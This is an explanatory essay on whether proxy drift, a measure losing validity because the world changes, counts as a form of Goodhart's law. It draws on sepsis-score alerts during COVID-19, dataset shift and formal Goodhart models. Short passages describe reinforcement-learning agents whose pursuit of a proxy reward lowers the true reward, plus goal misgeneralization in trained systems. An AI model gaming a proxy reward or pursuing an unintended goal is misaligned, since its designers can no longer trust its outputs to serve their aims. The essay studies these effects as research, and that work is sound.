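# Proxy drift in changing environments, and whether it is a form of Goodhart's law

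## How a measure can stop working when the world changes

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of something they care about but cannot easily measure. Schools use test scores to stand for learning, lenders use credit scores to stand for the chance of repayment, and hospitals use risk scores to find patients who may soon become dangerously ill. Each proxy relies on a relationship observed in past data, and that relationship may not last. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the best-known account of how the relationship ends when people start aiming at the measure. A proxy can also stop working when nobody has aimed at it, because the patients, the customers or the economy have changed. This is proxy drift, and whether it is a form of Goodhart's law is an open question.

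Something like this seems to have happened to the Epic Sepsis Model in the spring of 2020, although nobody was trying to push its scores up. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the model, which many US hospitals run, scores each patient's risk so that staff can step in early. Three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, the University of Michigan paused the alerts because nurses reported that there were too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts across four health systems, including Michigan's. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9 or 10% in the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it. Daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, while the number of patients in the hospitals fell by 35%.

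Wong and colleagues did not test whether the model had become less accurate. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct. The University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* gives the sicker patients as one reason for the jump in alerts and "dataset shift" (a mismatch between the data used to develop a model and the data it is used on) as another possible one. Under the second explanation, the model mistook fevers caused by COVID-19 for signs of bacterial sepsis.

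A different sepsis model provides better evidence of a measured loss of accuracy. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* reports on a model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 and tested on patients from 2017–2019. The paper illustrates the loss with 100 admissions, about 11 of which would involve sepsis. The model would miss one more of those 11 than it would have in 2008–2010, and it would raise seven more false alarms among the other 89. That is a modest decline over most of a decade, and perhaps more typical of drift than the effects of a pandemic are.

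### Goal, proxy, validity and optimization pressure

The goal, G, is what the user of a measure cares about, which here is whether a patient has sepsis. The proxy, M, is the measurable quantity used in place of G, which here is the risk score. Validity is how well M tracks G in the population and period in which M is used. A score can therefore be less valid in April than it was in February, even if the software hasn't changed.

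Optimization pressure is any selection or action that favours high values of M, whether it comes from the measure's user or from the people being measured. An employer applies it through selection when interviewing only the applicants with the top test scores, and applicants apply it through action when they cram for the test.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each tended to pick the monetary aggregate (a particular definition of "money") that had so far shown the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". In a recollection that a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law*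 (2018), he calls this a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

The more familiar wording came later, from outside economics. Hoskin (1996), in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, gave the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about audits of British universities in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), reworded this as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Goodhart's sentence requires "pressure" and "control purposes", and Strathern's requires a "target", so neither covers a measure that nobody is putting pressure on.

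Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, argued in the blog post *Goodhart Taxonomy* that the law covers at least four different mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, then worked these out more formally. They define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimization, of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. The four variants are:

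- Regressional Goodhart. If M equals G plus some random noise, then choosing cases with high M also means choosing cases with lucky noise, and their G will fall short of what M suggests. Height goes with basketball ability, but a random seven-footer is probably a worse player than the best player, who in Garrabrant's example stands 6'3". No inexact measure escapes this.

- Extremal Goodhart. Selection for high M moves into territory where the old relationship no longer holds, either because the learned relationship was too simple or because a different one applies beyond some boundary (a "change in regime"). Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11", needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play basketball at all.

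- Causal Goodhart. The user of the measure intervenes in the system and thereby breaks the link between M and G. Someone might site windmills with a model of local wind speeds, and build so many that they slow the wind.

- Adversarial Goodhart. Other people, with goals of their own, respond to the measure. The standard story, possibly a legend, has British authorities in colonial India paying a bounty for dead cobras, whereupon people bred cobras to kill.

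Goodhart himself has since helped to model the adversarial variant. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, consider a statistician who fits a prediction rule to honest data from one cohort and applies it to a second, whose members can misreport their characteristics at a cost. The outcome depends on the true characteristics in the same way in both cohorts, so the Goodhart effect comes from the misreporting alone. Suppose the rule is a ridge regression, which caps the sum of its squared coefficients at some value t, and the cost of lying grows with the square of the lie at a rate c. Every prediction for the second cohort is then too high by t/c. The error grows when the rule gives the characteristics more weight and shrinks when lying is more costly.

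### Three sources of drift

Proxy drift is a loss of validity caused by a change that would have happened even if nobody had optimized the proxy. Let P<sub>t</sub>(M, G) be the joint distribution of the proxy M and the goal G at time t, which gives how often each combination of their values occurs. Validity is some summary of that distribution, such as a correlation, a slope, or the share of high scorers who are true cases. Validity can therefore fall only if P<sub>t</sub>(M, G) changes, but not every change lowers it. For example, if everyone's M rises by two points and nothing else changes, the correlation stays the same even though the distribution has shifted.

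The distribution P<sub>t</sub>(M, G) also doesn't show what caused it to change. Cheating and a pandemic could in principle produce the same new distribution, but only cheating would be a Goodhart effect. The definition of drift includes the condition that the change would have happened anyway, which is a claim about causes.

To see where a change can enter, let X stand for the features of a case: a patient's age, temperature, infections and so on. If M and G have no connection except through X, then

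P<sub>t</sub>(M, G) = Σ<sub>x</sub> P<sub>t</sub>(x) · P<sub>t</sub>(G | x) · P<sub>t</sub>(M | x).

Each factor on the right can change on its own. The first is the mix of cases, the second is the relationship between features and goal, and the third is the measuring instrument.

Statisticians call it covariate shift when the mix of cases changes but the relationship between their features and the goal stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that learns to recognise cats and dogs from photographs and then has to label cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, but it doesn't look like anything in the training set. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) gives the more ordinary example of a business that predicts its customers' behaviour from socio-economic factors while the make-up of its customer base gradually changes.

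Concept drift is a change over time in the relationship between observed features and the goal. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) offers a change in loan interest rates, after which the same person may be a different credit risk. (Usage varies. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review, applies the term to any change in the joint distribution, which would make covariate shift a kind of concept drift. The narrower sense is more useful for asking why a proxy failed.)

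The boundary between covariate shift and concept drift is not always obvious. The credit-scoring paper describes a model that scores people by income and slowly fails as the economy grows and wages rise, and it classifies this as covariate shift. That is right if people move to higher incomes and a given income still indicates the same thing about repayment. But if prices have risen too, a given income buys less and probably signals less about repayment, which is concept drift.

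The measuring instrument can also change while the cases and the goal stay the same. *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers* describes how new diagnosis codes came in during the coronavirus pandemic, and how models trained on the older codes performed worse from 2020 onwards. The machine-learning literature has no settled category for such cases. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* treats an updated screening procedure, which alters the laboratory values a model relies on, as covariate shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) treats a new threshold for counting a case as positive as concept shift. The difference is that the screening procedure produces the model's inputs, while the threshold determines the outcome the model has to predict. For someone relying on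 a proxy, though, the practical situation is similar, because the readings no longer mean what they did even though the patients are the same.

Hospitals in the spring of 2020 may well have had all of these changes at once: sicker patients, fevers that no longer suggested a bacterial infection, and new codes.

### A worked example with two groups

Suppose a population contains two groups. In group A, G rises by 1.0 for each unit of M. In group B it rises by only 0.2. The groups are otherwise alike, with the same average and the same spread of M. The slope for the whole population is then the average of the two slopes, weighted by the groups' sizes. When B makes up 10% of the population, that is

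0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92.

When B has grown to 60%, it is

0.4 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52.

Nobody has acted on M, each individual's M relates to G as it did before, and the proxy is still as good within each group. But anyone who still expects 0.92 units of G for each unit of M now overestimates the gain by about 77%. The correlation between M and G also drops, from about 0.86 to about 0.63 if M has a variance of 1, the groups have the same average G, and random noise adds a variance of 0.25 to G.

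The name for this change depends on what the user has recorded. If the data include group membership, it is pure covariate shift, because the mix of groups has changed but the relationship within each group has not. The user can then keep a separate slope for each group and lose nothing. If the data include only M, the relationship between M and the goal has changed, so the same event is concept drift. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) shows, with examples and proofs, that a shift that counts as covariate shift when all the information is available may no longer count as one when some of it is missing. Users of proxies rarely record everything that matters, so much of what looks to them like a changed relationship may be a change in the population.

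### What "nobody is optimizing" can mean

Sometimes people observe a proxy without acting on it. Suppose an economist plots a monetary aggregate every month, but nobody uses it to make decisions. If the aggregate stops tracking inflation, optimization played no part in the failure, so it is not a Goodhart effect under Manheim and Garrabrant's definition. In their terms, the aggregate is a measure, which is a mapping from states of the world to numbers, and it would become a metric if someone used it to make decisions.

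The harder case is a proxy that guides decisions but fails for an unrelated reason. The sepsis score guided decisions through alerts, which were meant to draw someone's attention. Wong and colleagues counted a score of 6 or higher as an alert. Manheim and Garrabrant model selection pressure in much the same way, with a regulator who picks a threshold c and admits only the states where M is at least c. So there was selection on the proxy both before and during the pandemic, but that selection did not cause the pandemic. The scores would presumably have risen just the same if the hospitals had run the model without showing anyone the scores.

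Much of the dispute concerns cases like this one. People who call it a Goodhart failure can point out that the harm came from relying on the proxy, since an outdated score does no harm if nobody uses it. Their opponents can reply that people can rely on a measure without causing it to fail.

Goodhart's own evidence combines outside shocks with the effects of targeting. He recalled that the oil shock, the jump in inflation and the property boom and bust of 1973–74 might have been expected to weaken the monetary relationships somewhat, even without targets. But he was struck that the aggregates chosen as targets seemed to have broken down worst. In effect, he was comparing proxies that central banks only watched with proxies they acted on, and attributing the extra damage to control. The comparison suggests that control did damage, but it doesn't isolate that effect, because the banks had picked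 the aggregates with the steadiest records. Some of that steadiness was probably luck, so those aggregates had more room to deteriorate even if no one had ever targeted them.

Drift could be classified in four ways. It may lie outside Goodhart's law, because the law describes what optimization does to a measure and drift would happen even without optimization. It may be a further kind of Goodhart failure that the taxonomy leaves out, because a user who acts on a stale proxy gets the same bad results whatever made it stale. Drift and Goodhart effects may both be instances of distribution shift, which covers any difference between the data used to build a proxy and the data it is later applied to. Or drift may be a case of goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations even though its training feedback was correct.

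## The view that Goodhart's law requires optimization

The simplest argument for excluding drift from Goodhart's law is that the law describes what optimization pressure does to a measure, and drift happens without that pressure. Manheim and Garrabrant's definition requires that optimization cause the collapse of the relationship between the measure and the goal. A collapse that merely coincides with optimization doesn't count, however much harm follows.

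Manheim and Garrabrant's four variants fit the definition. None of them occurs when people leave the measure alone. They write that the regressional and extremal variants "require selection pressure". In regressional Goodhart, the noise in M averages zero across everyone, so M overstates G only once the user picks out the high scorers. Causal Goodhart requires the user to intervene, and adversarial Goodhart requires somebody else to respond.

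Garrabrant had already used a similar idea to tell the variants apart. *Goodhart Taxonomy* points out that causal Goodhart goes away if the user only looks for cases where the proxy is high, instead of forcing the proxy up. Playing basketball won't make someone taller, but looking on a basketball team is still a good way to find tall people. The idea extends easily to cases where the user neither selects nor intervenes, and drift still occurs in those cases.

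Widening the law would also remove most of its content. The law now implies that measures under pressure should deteriorate more than measures people only watch, which could turn out to be false. Goodhart made this kind of comparison when he noticed that the monetary aggregates chosen as targets had broken down worst. If a collapse for any reason counts, the law becomes the claim that statistical regularities tend not to last, which is probably true but gives no reason to hesitate before turning a measure into a target.

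A definition alone can't settle whether Goodhart's law requires optimization. Manheim and Garrabrant offer theirs for use in their own paper, and they admit that people have stretched the phrase "Goodhart's law" so far that its meaning may be ambiguous. Anyone who prefers a broader meaning can stipulate one. The case for excluding proxy drift therefore depends on whether it is worth distinguishing failures that involve optimization from those that don't.

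### The argument about sugar

Garrabrant had to defend the role of optimization soon after he published his taxonomy. *Goodhart Taxonomy* uses the human taste for sugar as an example of extremal Goodhart. Sugar was correlated with nutrition in an ancestral environment where it was scarce, but people then pursued it, got far too much and became less healthy. A reader objected in the comments that sugar had been a proxy for calories, not vitamins, and that our ancestors would have benefited from Twinkies. In the reader's view, the proxy was accurate, and the problem was that people evolved an open-ended liking for something harmful in large amounts. Garrabrant replied that this was what he meant. He said people had "learned" that sugar was good when it was scarce, and the proxy stopped working once they got better at obtaining it.

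The reader was not persuaded that extrapolating beyond the range of one's data is Goodharting, and reserved the term for a narrower case. In that case, either the signal or the value stays within its familiar range but the two no longer go together, as when artificial sweeteners provide sweetness without calories.

Garrabrant's answer is probably the clearest short statement of the case for exclusion. He did not think every mismatch between training data and environment was an instance of Goodhart's law. Sugar qualified because people were optimizing for the proxy, which made the proxy large, and this caused the environment to stop matching the training data.

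Both links in that chain are necessary. If a change in climate had covered the ancestral landscape with sugar cane before anyone thought of planting it, sugar would have been abundant and the environment would no longer have matched the one in which the taste for it evolved. But the pursuit of sugar would not have caused the change, so on Garrabrant's reasoning the mismatch would not be an instance of Goodhart's law, even if people with a sweet tooth became just as ill.

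The reader's narrower usage distinguishes cases by range rather than cause. Oddly, it excludes the sugar glut, where consumption went far beyond anything in the ancestral past, but read literally, it includes some drift. For example, a soil disease that left fruit as sweet as ever but stripped out its nutrients would separate the signal from the value without anyone optimizing anything. Including such cases is presumably unintended, since artificial sweeteners exist because manufacturers cater to a taste for sweetness.

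A second discussion of sugar contains what may be the earliest name for drift in this literature. *Goodhart’s Imperius*, an essay based on a workshop class from around 2017, describes natural selection as having turned sweetness, a measure of nutrition, into a target. That worked until people learned to separate the sugar from the nutrients. A comment on the essay distinguishes three levels of Goodhart's law:

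- the ordinary cost of using an inexact proxy
- optimizing so hard that one reaches cases where the correlation fails
- an adversary who exploits the proxy

The commenter then contrasts the second level with a simpler story, in which pure sugar was absent from the ancestral environment and is present now, so old habits give bad results. The commenter suggests that just using a bad proxy like this might be called "Goodhart Level 0". Sugar belongs on the second level because people changed the environment by optimizing for sugar.

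The commenter was almost certainly Garrabrant. The comment refers readers to a mathematical version of the same idea, and *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse* sets out the same three levels mathematically. That post also shares an example with *Goodhart Taxonomy*, which seems to have replaced it.

"Level 0" could mean the weakest form of Goodhart's law or something that falls short of it. The second reading is more likely, because the commenter says he barely wants to call even the first level Goodhart's law, so a level below it presumably doesn't count. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* expresses a similar doubt about regressional Goodhart. But the commenter's remark about level 0 is a "maybe" in a parenthesis in a blog comment, so it is weak evidence.

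### A boundary that selection crosses and a boundary that moves

Of the existing categories, change in regime, a form of extremal Goodhart, comes closest to drift. With a as the boundary, Manheim and Garrabrant model it as

G = M + x, where M ≤ a

G = M + y, where M > a.

Let x = 0, y = −5 and a = 10. Up to 10, each case is worth exactly what the proxy indicates, and beyond 10 it is worth five less. There are then two ways for a user to be let down:

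| Situation | Boundary a | Chosen M | Resulting G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| The user selects harder | 10 | 12 | 7 |
| The boundary moves | 6 | 8 | 3 |

In the second row, the user sought a higher M and crossed the boundary. The rule connecting M to G has not changed, so M = 12 would also have yielded 7 at the start. Stopping at M = 10 would have yielded G = 10, and the user would have to push M beyond 15 to do better. In the third row, the user keeps the same M, but it now yields 3 instead of 8 because the boundary has dropped below it.

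Manheim and Garrabrant describe change in regime as selection moving into a region where the relationship between the proxy and the goal is different. This covers the second row. In the third row, a change in the environment has put the user in such a region, and the equation alone doesn't show whether selection or the environment caused the shift.

Selection also played a part in the third row. It put the user among those who lost, at 8 rather than a safe 5, presumably because the user preferred high values of M. But something other than selection moved the boundary. If nobody had selected and the cases had been spread evenly from 0 to 10, those between 6 and 10 would still have lost five units.

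Only one of the paper's two examples of change in regime clearly fits its definition. In that example, the relationship between height and wind speed changes above the atmospheric boundary layer (the lowest part of the atmosphere, where the ground affects the wind). Someone searching for ever windier sites would climb until the old relationship failed, which is extremal Goodhart as the paper defines it. In the other example, a wind gauge reads too low once the wind exceeds what its designers allowed for, so measured speed no longer relates to damage in the usual way. An ordinary storm would be enough to cause this without anyone seeking high readings, and by the paper's definition that is not a Goodhart effect. The gauge therefore illustrates the paper's equation better than the law, which slightly weakens the case for excluding proxy drift from Goodhart's law.

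The effect described by causal Goodhart can also occur without an optimizer. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine two tests with correlated scores and a teacher who trains students in general test-taking skills. The training changes something that both scores depend on, and the correlation between them will probably fall. Suppose each score is the student's test-taking skill plus independent noise with a variance of 0.25. If skill has a variance of 1, the correlation is 1/1.25 = 0.8. If training makes the students more alike, reducing the variance of skill to 0.25, the correlation falls to 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. It would fall by the same amount if the students had become more alike because different families moved into the area.

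These lookalike cases help the argument for excluding drift. If outside events can produce the same statistical pattern as a Goodhart effect, the pattern can't define the effect, and the obvious alternative is to define it by its cause.

### Formal models change the pressure and hold the rest still

The mathematical work on Goodhart's law mostly follows the same division. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the error. In their main results, ξ is independent of G. They represent optimization by keeping only the top fraction α of cases, ranked by M, and ask how the correlation between M and G among those cases changes as α shrinks.

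The effect of selecting harder on a proxy depends on how often very large errors occur. If the goal and the error both follow normal distributions, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top cases goes to zero, but extremely slowly. When the error has half the standard deviation of the goal, for example, the correlation is about 0.89 over all cases and still roughly 0.4 among the top one in a million. If the goal is bounded and the error follows a power law, which makes huge errors much more common, the correlation among the top cases can become negative, and selecting harder lowers the expected value of the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a strong Goodhart's law. They warn that even with an overall correlation of 0.99, keeping less than the top 14% can be counterproductive. Safely picking the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

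In these theorems, α varies while the joint distribution of M and G stays fixed. Drift is a change in that distribution over time, and the theorems have no time variable.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the error is independent of the goal, but they keep the joint distribution fixed. They condition on M being greater than some threshold m and then let m rise. In the case where goal and error are jointly normal, with variances v and w and covariance c, the expected goal among the selected cases approaches

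m × (v + c) / (v + w + 2c).

If the goal varies more than the error does, it keeps growing as m rises, even though its correlation with the proxy shrinks towards zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this outcome benign. They also construct an example where large errors tend to accompany low values of the goal. In that example, the expected goal falls towards its minimum as m rises.

We can represent drift by applying the formula twice, with a different w each time. If v = 1, w = 0.25 and c = 0, each extra unit of threshold adds 0.8 units of goal. If the measuring instrument then deteriorates and w rises to 0.6, each extra unit adds only about 0.63. But the theorem is about what happens as m increases, and m hasn't changed here.

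*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments with the same structure. In reinforcement learning, an agent looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward, and designers often have to use a proxy for the reward they want. The researchers built small artificial environments, such as grids to cross and cliffs to avoid, and gave each a true reward and a series of proxies that differed from it by varying amounts. They then increased the optimization pressure, from behaviour that largely ignored the proxy to behaviour that pursued it as far as possible. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward ended below a peak it had reached at lower pressure. The researchers used many environments but never changed one during a run, so drift could not have occurred. The experiments are a clean demonstration of a Goodhart effect because only the extra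 pressure can account for the decline.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also discuss a partial exception, algorithms that change their own surroundings after release. They simulate a recommendation system whose users' stated preferences move towards whatever it has already shown them. The designer picks the best of 100,000 candidate settings using a measure that underestimates how far users will be drawn in. The measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.8 across the candidates, yet the setting with the highest measured score, 61,099, scores only 986 on the goal. The best available setting would have scored 56,539. The data do shift here, but in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's notation the future data depend only on which algorithm the designer releases.

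How strongly this supports the view is debatable. The three papers are by people interested in optimization, who would naturally vary it and hold everything else fixed so that they could prove a theorem or interpret an experiment. None of them argues that drift falls outside Goodhart's law. Their work does show that a substantial theory of the law is possible without mentioning drift, and that adding drift would require a new variable, not just a new value for an existing one.

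### Would the proxy have failed anyway?

The case for excluding drift from Goodhart's law leads to a counterfactual test. A proxy's failure is drift if it would have happened even had nobody optimized the proxy, and a Goodhart effect otherwise. By this test, the cobra breeding was a Goodhart effect, and any damage the pandemic did to the sepsis scores was drift.

On this view, the optimization must target the particular proxy in question. Suppose a lender's credit score relies on whether people pay their phone bills, and the phone companies begin to write off late payments to meet their own subscriber targets. A clean payment record is now weaker evidence of a borrower's creditworthiness. This is drift for the lender, because the phone companies were optimizing for subscribers and nobody was optimizing for the lender's score, which would have lost validity even if the lender had never used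 it.

A failure can also be due partly to optimization and partly to drift. If a proxy's correlation with its goal falls from 0.8 to 0.5, and would have fallen to 0.7 without optimization, then optimization accounts for 0.2 of the loss and drift for 0.1, assuming that neither makes the other worse. It is usually more sensible to ask how much of a failure would have happened without optimization than to ask whether the failure is a case of Goodhart's law.

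The test is unreliable when there are two sufficient causes. Suppose applicants learn to game a credit score in March, and a recession begins in June that would have ruined the score anyway. Someone who applies the test in July will find that the score would have failed without the gaming, and may call the whole episode drift, even though gaming broke the score in March. Asking whether the score would have failed *when it did* gives the right answer for the spring. From June onwards, either cause is enough, so removing only one would change nothing, and the test can't assign the failure to either. Philosophers know this as a general problem with counterfactual accounts of causation.

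This view is hard to apply because real data rarely show what would have happened if people had not optimized for the measure.

### Where Manheim puts outdated measures

Manheim's later solo paper, *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2020), is about designing metrics for management and public policy. It begins with three circumstances in which metrics have failed publicly. The measure may not match the true goal well enough, the system may encourage cheating, or people may keep using a once-useful measure "despite underlying changes that make it no longer relevant". The third is close to a description of proxy drift.

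A little later he identifies four issues that lead to what he calls the Goodhart-Campbell failure modes (Donald Campbell was a social scientist who made a similar observation about social indicators). They are:

- a correlation that weakens once people select on the metric
- rewards for something that doesn't cause the desired outcome
- a preference for whatever is easy to measure
- goals that are confused or in conflict

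Outdated measures are not on this list. This suggests that Manheim regards them as a failure of metrics but not as a Goodhart failure, which would agree with the definition he wrote with Garrabrant, though he never says so. He may instead have left them off because his paper is mainly about incentives and gaming, and the other two circumstances from his opening reappear under the four headings.

Manheim lists drift separately, but he also doesn't insist on the distinction when he gives practical advice. He writes that even good metrics tend to go wrong over time "as systems and behaviors change", and he recommends scheduled reviews to limit these "systemic drifts". He uses one phrase for changing systems, which sound like drift, and changing behaviour, which sounds like a response to the metric. His examples are overzealous salespeople and intrusive advertising, which are responses to incentives.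 It would therefore be a stretch to cite him as having ruled out drift as a form of Goodhart's law.

### Whether the cause matters to the person harmed

A nurse with a ward full of false alarms has little reason to care whether a virus or a vendor's ambition made the score go wrong, because the patients and the wasted time are the same either way. Someone who relied on a proxy and got a bad result might reasonably say that a theory of proxy failure should begin with the failure and need not sort failures by their history.

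The best argument for distinguishing drift from Goodhart effects is that knowing the cause of a failure helps to predict the next one. A Goodhart effect can't begin before optimization does, so monitoring for it should start when a measure begins to have consequences. Drift can begin at any time, even while the measure is unused, so monitoring for it means watching for outside events such as a new disease or a change in the customer base.

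The cause also indicates whether optimizing less will help. Manheim and Garrabrant note that the importance of Goodhart effects depends on how strongly the proxy is optimized, and an example from *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse* shows how much this can matter. The proxy is a whole number from 0 to 1,000, with every value equally likely. The goal equals the proxy, except that at 1,000 the goal is 0. Their correlation over the whole range is about 0.99. Someone who keeps the highest of ten random draws has a 1% chance of picking 1,000, but with a thousand draws the chance is 63%. The relationship between proxy and goal is the same in both searches, and searching less would avoid most of the danger.

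Putting less weight on a proxy helps less with drift than with the effects of optimization. If hospitals had given the sepsis score half as much weight in the spring of 2020, a mistaken alert would have done less damage, but the score would have been no better at telling COVID-19 from sepsis.

The contrast isn't completely sharp. A Goodhart effect needn't grow smoothly with pressure. In the boundary example, the user loses nothing up to M = 10 and then loses five units at once. Pressure can also affect who is harmed by drift, since a user content with M = 5 would have lost nothing when the boundary fell to 6. But users could not have kept the boundary at 10 by applying less pressure.

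This is a good reason to find out which kind of failure has occurred, but a weaker reason to deny that drift is a kind of Goodhart failure, because the recognised variants differ in similar ways. Regressional Goodhart is present from the first selection, while adversarial Goodhart arises only after other people have noticed the measure and worked out how to exploit it, and Manheim and Garrabrant put both under the same law.

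## The view that drift is a missing kind of Goodhart failure

People can use Manheim and Garrabrant's four variants as a checklist before relying on a measure, asking how noisy it is, whether it still works at extreme values, whether acting on it will disturb the thing it measures, and whether anyone will game it. A hospital that asked these questions about a sepsis score in 2019 could have got four reassuring answers and still have had to switch off the alerts in the spring of 2020. The practical argument for including drift is that a list of ways acting on a proxy goes wrong ought to cover this one. Garrabrant claimed only that there were "at least" four mechanisms, so a fifth would not contradict him.

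*Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* presents a classification that already covers drift. In it, Mateusz wrote up the ideas of a colleague at Convergence Analysis, a research organisation that works on risks from AI.

### Nine ways for a causal model to be wrong

The typology describes a decision with three variables. The user intervenes on I to change a target T and sees the result only through a measure M, so the causal chain runs I → T → M. Each variable is a function of its direct causes and its own random component. Someone who knew all the relevant facts about these relationships could in principle work out the best intervention, and Mateusz concludes that every Goodhart problem comes from misunderstanding the relationships.

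A user can misunderstand the structure (which variables matter, and which cause which), the function (how much effect a given cause has) or the randomness (how the random components are distributed). The typology pairs each kind of mistake with each of three reasons for it. In a learning failure, the model was already wrong when the user learned it. In a transfer failure, the model was right then but was out of date by the time the user acted. In a non-interference failure, the model would have been right, but the user's own action made it wrong through some route that the model leaves out.

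Mateusz groups his examples by row but not by column. The learning failures below are his, and the other columns adapt or add to them:

| | Learning failure | Transfer failure | Non-interference failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Drug developers target the plaques seen in Alzheimer's disease, which may be only a symptom | Insects lay their eggs on asphalt instead of water | A school drills pupils in exam technique, which gives them a second route to high marks |
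| Function | Doctors tell parents to keep allergens away from small children, which has the opposite effect to the one they want | A government restricts births to avert famine after crop yields have risen | A developer builds so many windmills that they slow the wind |
| Randomness | Planners underestimate how often very severe accidents happen | A town designs a flood wall from old records after the river has become more erratic | The wall narrows the river, and flood levels become more erratic |

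Drift belongs in the middle column. The review *The evolution of personality disorders* uses the insects to illustrate an ecological trap. An animal in such a trap follows a cue that used to help it survive or reproduce, but that a change in its surroundings has made misleading. In the past, surfaces that looked like water to insects were water. Roads are now a second cause of that appearance, which changes the causal structure, and nobody built them to deceive insects.

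The famine example adapts Malthusianism, the theory that population can grow exponentially while food supply grows only linearly, until famine or war follows. On a common reading of economic history, the theory described farming societies fairly well until about the time Malthus published it. Afterwards, land and labour still produced food, but much more of it, so the function changed within the same structure.

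As an example of a change in randomness, suppose a river's highest level each year follows a normal distribution with a mean of 3 metres and a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, and a town builds a wall 4.5 metres high. The river will rise above the wall about once in 740 years. If the standard deviation then grows to 0.75 metres, this will happen about once in 44 years, even though the average yearly high is the same and rain causes floods just as before.

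### When an outdated model counts as a Goodhart failure

Mateusz defines a Goodhart failure by two conditions. First, the user changes one variable, expecting the target to follow as it has in the past, and the result falls short. Second, on learning this, the user can see that a different intervention would have been better. In his example, someone wants as much fruit in a basket as possible but controls only the number of apples. They should add the maximum of 100, whatever they believe about the bananas. If there are few bananas, the total is disappointing, but there is no Goodhart failure because 100 apples was still the right choice.

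Neither condition requires that optimization caused the shortfall. In the earlier example of a moving boundary, the user who kept M at 8 got 3 units of G instead of 8, and could have got 6 by choosing M = 6. This is a Goodhart failure by Mateusz's definition, although the user did nothing to move the boundary.

The definition covers only drift that changes what the user ought to do. In the population with two groups, the gain in G for each unit of M fell from 0.92 to 0.52 as group B grew. If raising M has no downside, the result is disappointing, but the user should still raise M as much as possible, so this drift doesn't qualify. If each unit of M has a downside equivalent to losing 0.6 units of G, a net gain of 0.32 per unit has become a net loss of 0.08, and the user should have stopped raising M. The sepsis score's drift would qualify if some cut-off other than 6 would have served the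 wards better in April 2020.

Another argument for counting drift as a Goodhart failure is that it would make the typology more consistent. Mateusz describes adversarial Goodhart as just a special case of the environment changing between learning and intervention. In the cobra story, more dead cobras meant fewer live ones until people started breeding them. If wild cobras had instead multiplied during a run of warm years, the number of dead cobras would also have become a bad measure, and officials would have been misled in much the same way. It can seem arbitrary to call only the breeding case a Goodhart failure.

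The argument isn't conclusive. Even if some Goodhart failures are special cases of environmental change, other environmental changes needn't be Goodhart failures, just as most deaths aren't crimes even though murder is a kind of death. Someone who thinks Goodhart's law is about the effects of pressure can agree that cobra breeding changed the environment, but say it counts as a Goodhart failure only because the bounty caused it.

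### Doubts about the typology

One of Mateusz's footnotes conflicts with his inclusion of transfer failures. It defines a Goodhart problem as a collapse in the correlation between the intervention and the target when someone puts optimization pressure on the intervention, and a Goodhart failure as a Goodhart problem left unaddressed. But the link between watery-looking surfaces and water weakened when people built roads, and would have weakened even if no insect had been looking for somewhere to lay eggs. On a generous reading, "when" means only "at the time", so a stale correlation counts as collapsing once somebody acts on it. Drift then fits the definition, but this reading ignores that the correlation had collapsed before anyone acted.

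Mateusz also writes that, for his purpose, it doesn't matter whether a model was always wrong or has gone out of date, because the user needs a model that will be right at the time of intervention. This makes his typology weaker support for treating drift as a separate kind of failure. Elsewhere he suggests that the reason for a failure may matter when choosing how to prevent it. It surely does, because careful testing at the outset can reveal that a proxy is already bad but not that a later change will make it bad.

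Transfer failures may also not be a fundamental category. Mateusz says that, strictly speaking, intervening on a variable can't alter a causal diagram, and if it seems to, the diagram probably left something out. The same reasoning applies to drift. A diagram that included roads would have been correct before and after people built them, so the insects' mistake could be classed as learning a structure with a missing variable. Transfer failure is still a useful category in practice, because nobody can list everything that might one day vary.

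More seriously, the principle that all Goodhart problems come from misunderstanding causal relationships conflicts with Manheim and Garrabrant's account of causal Goodhart. They write that it requires neither uncertainty nor an incorrect understanding of the relationships, since the regulator's action produces the effect. If they are right, having a wrong model isn't what makes something a Goodhart failure, so drift doesn't count as one just because it leaves people with wrong models. But their position is not entirely clear, because they later attribute causal Goodhart to mistaken or missing understanding, or to a lack of foresight.

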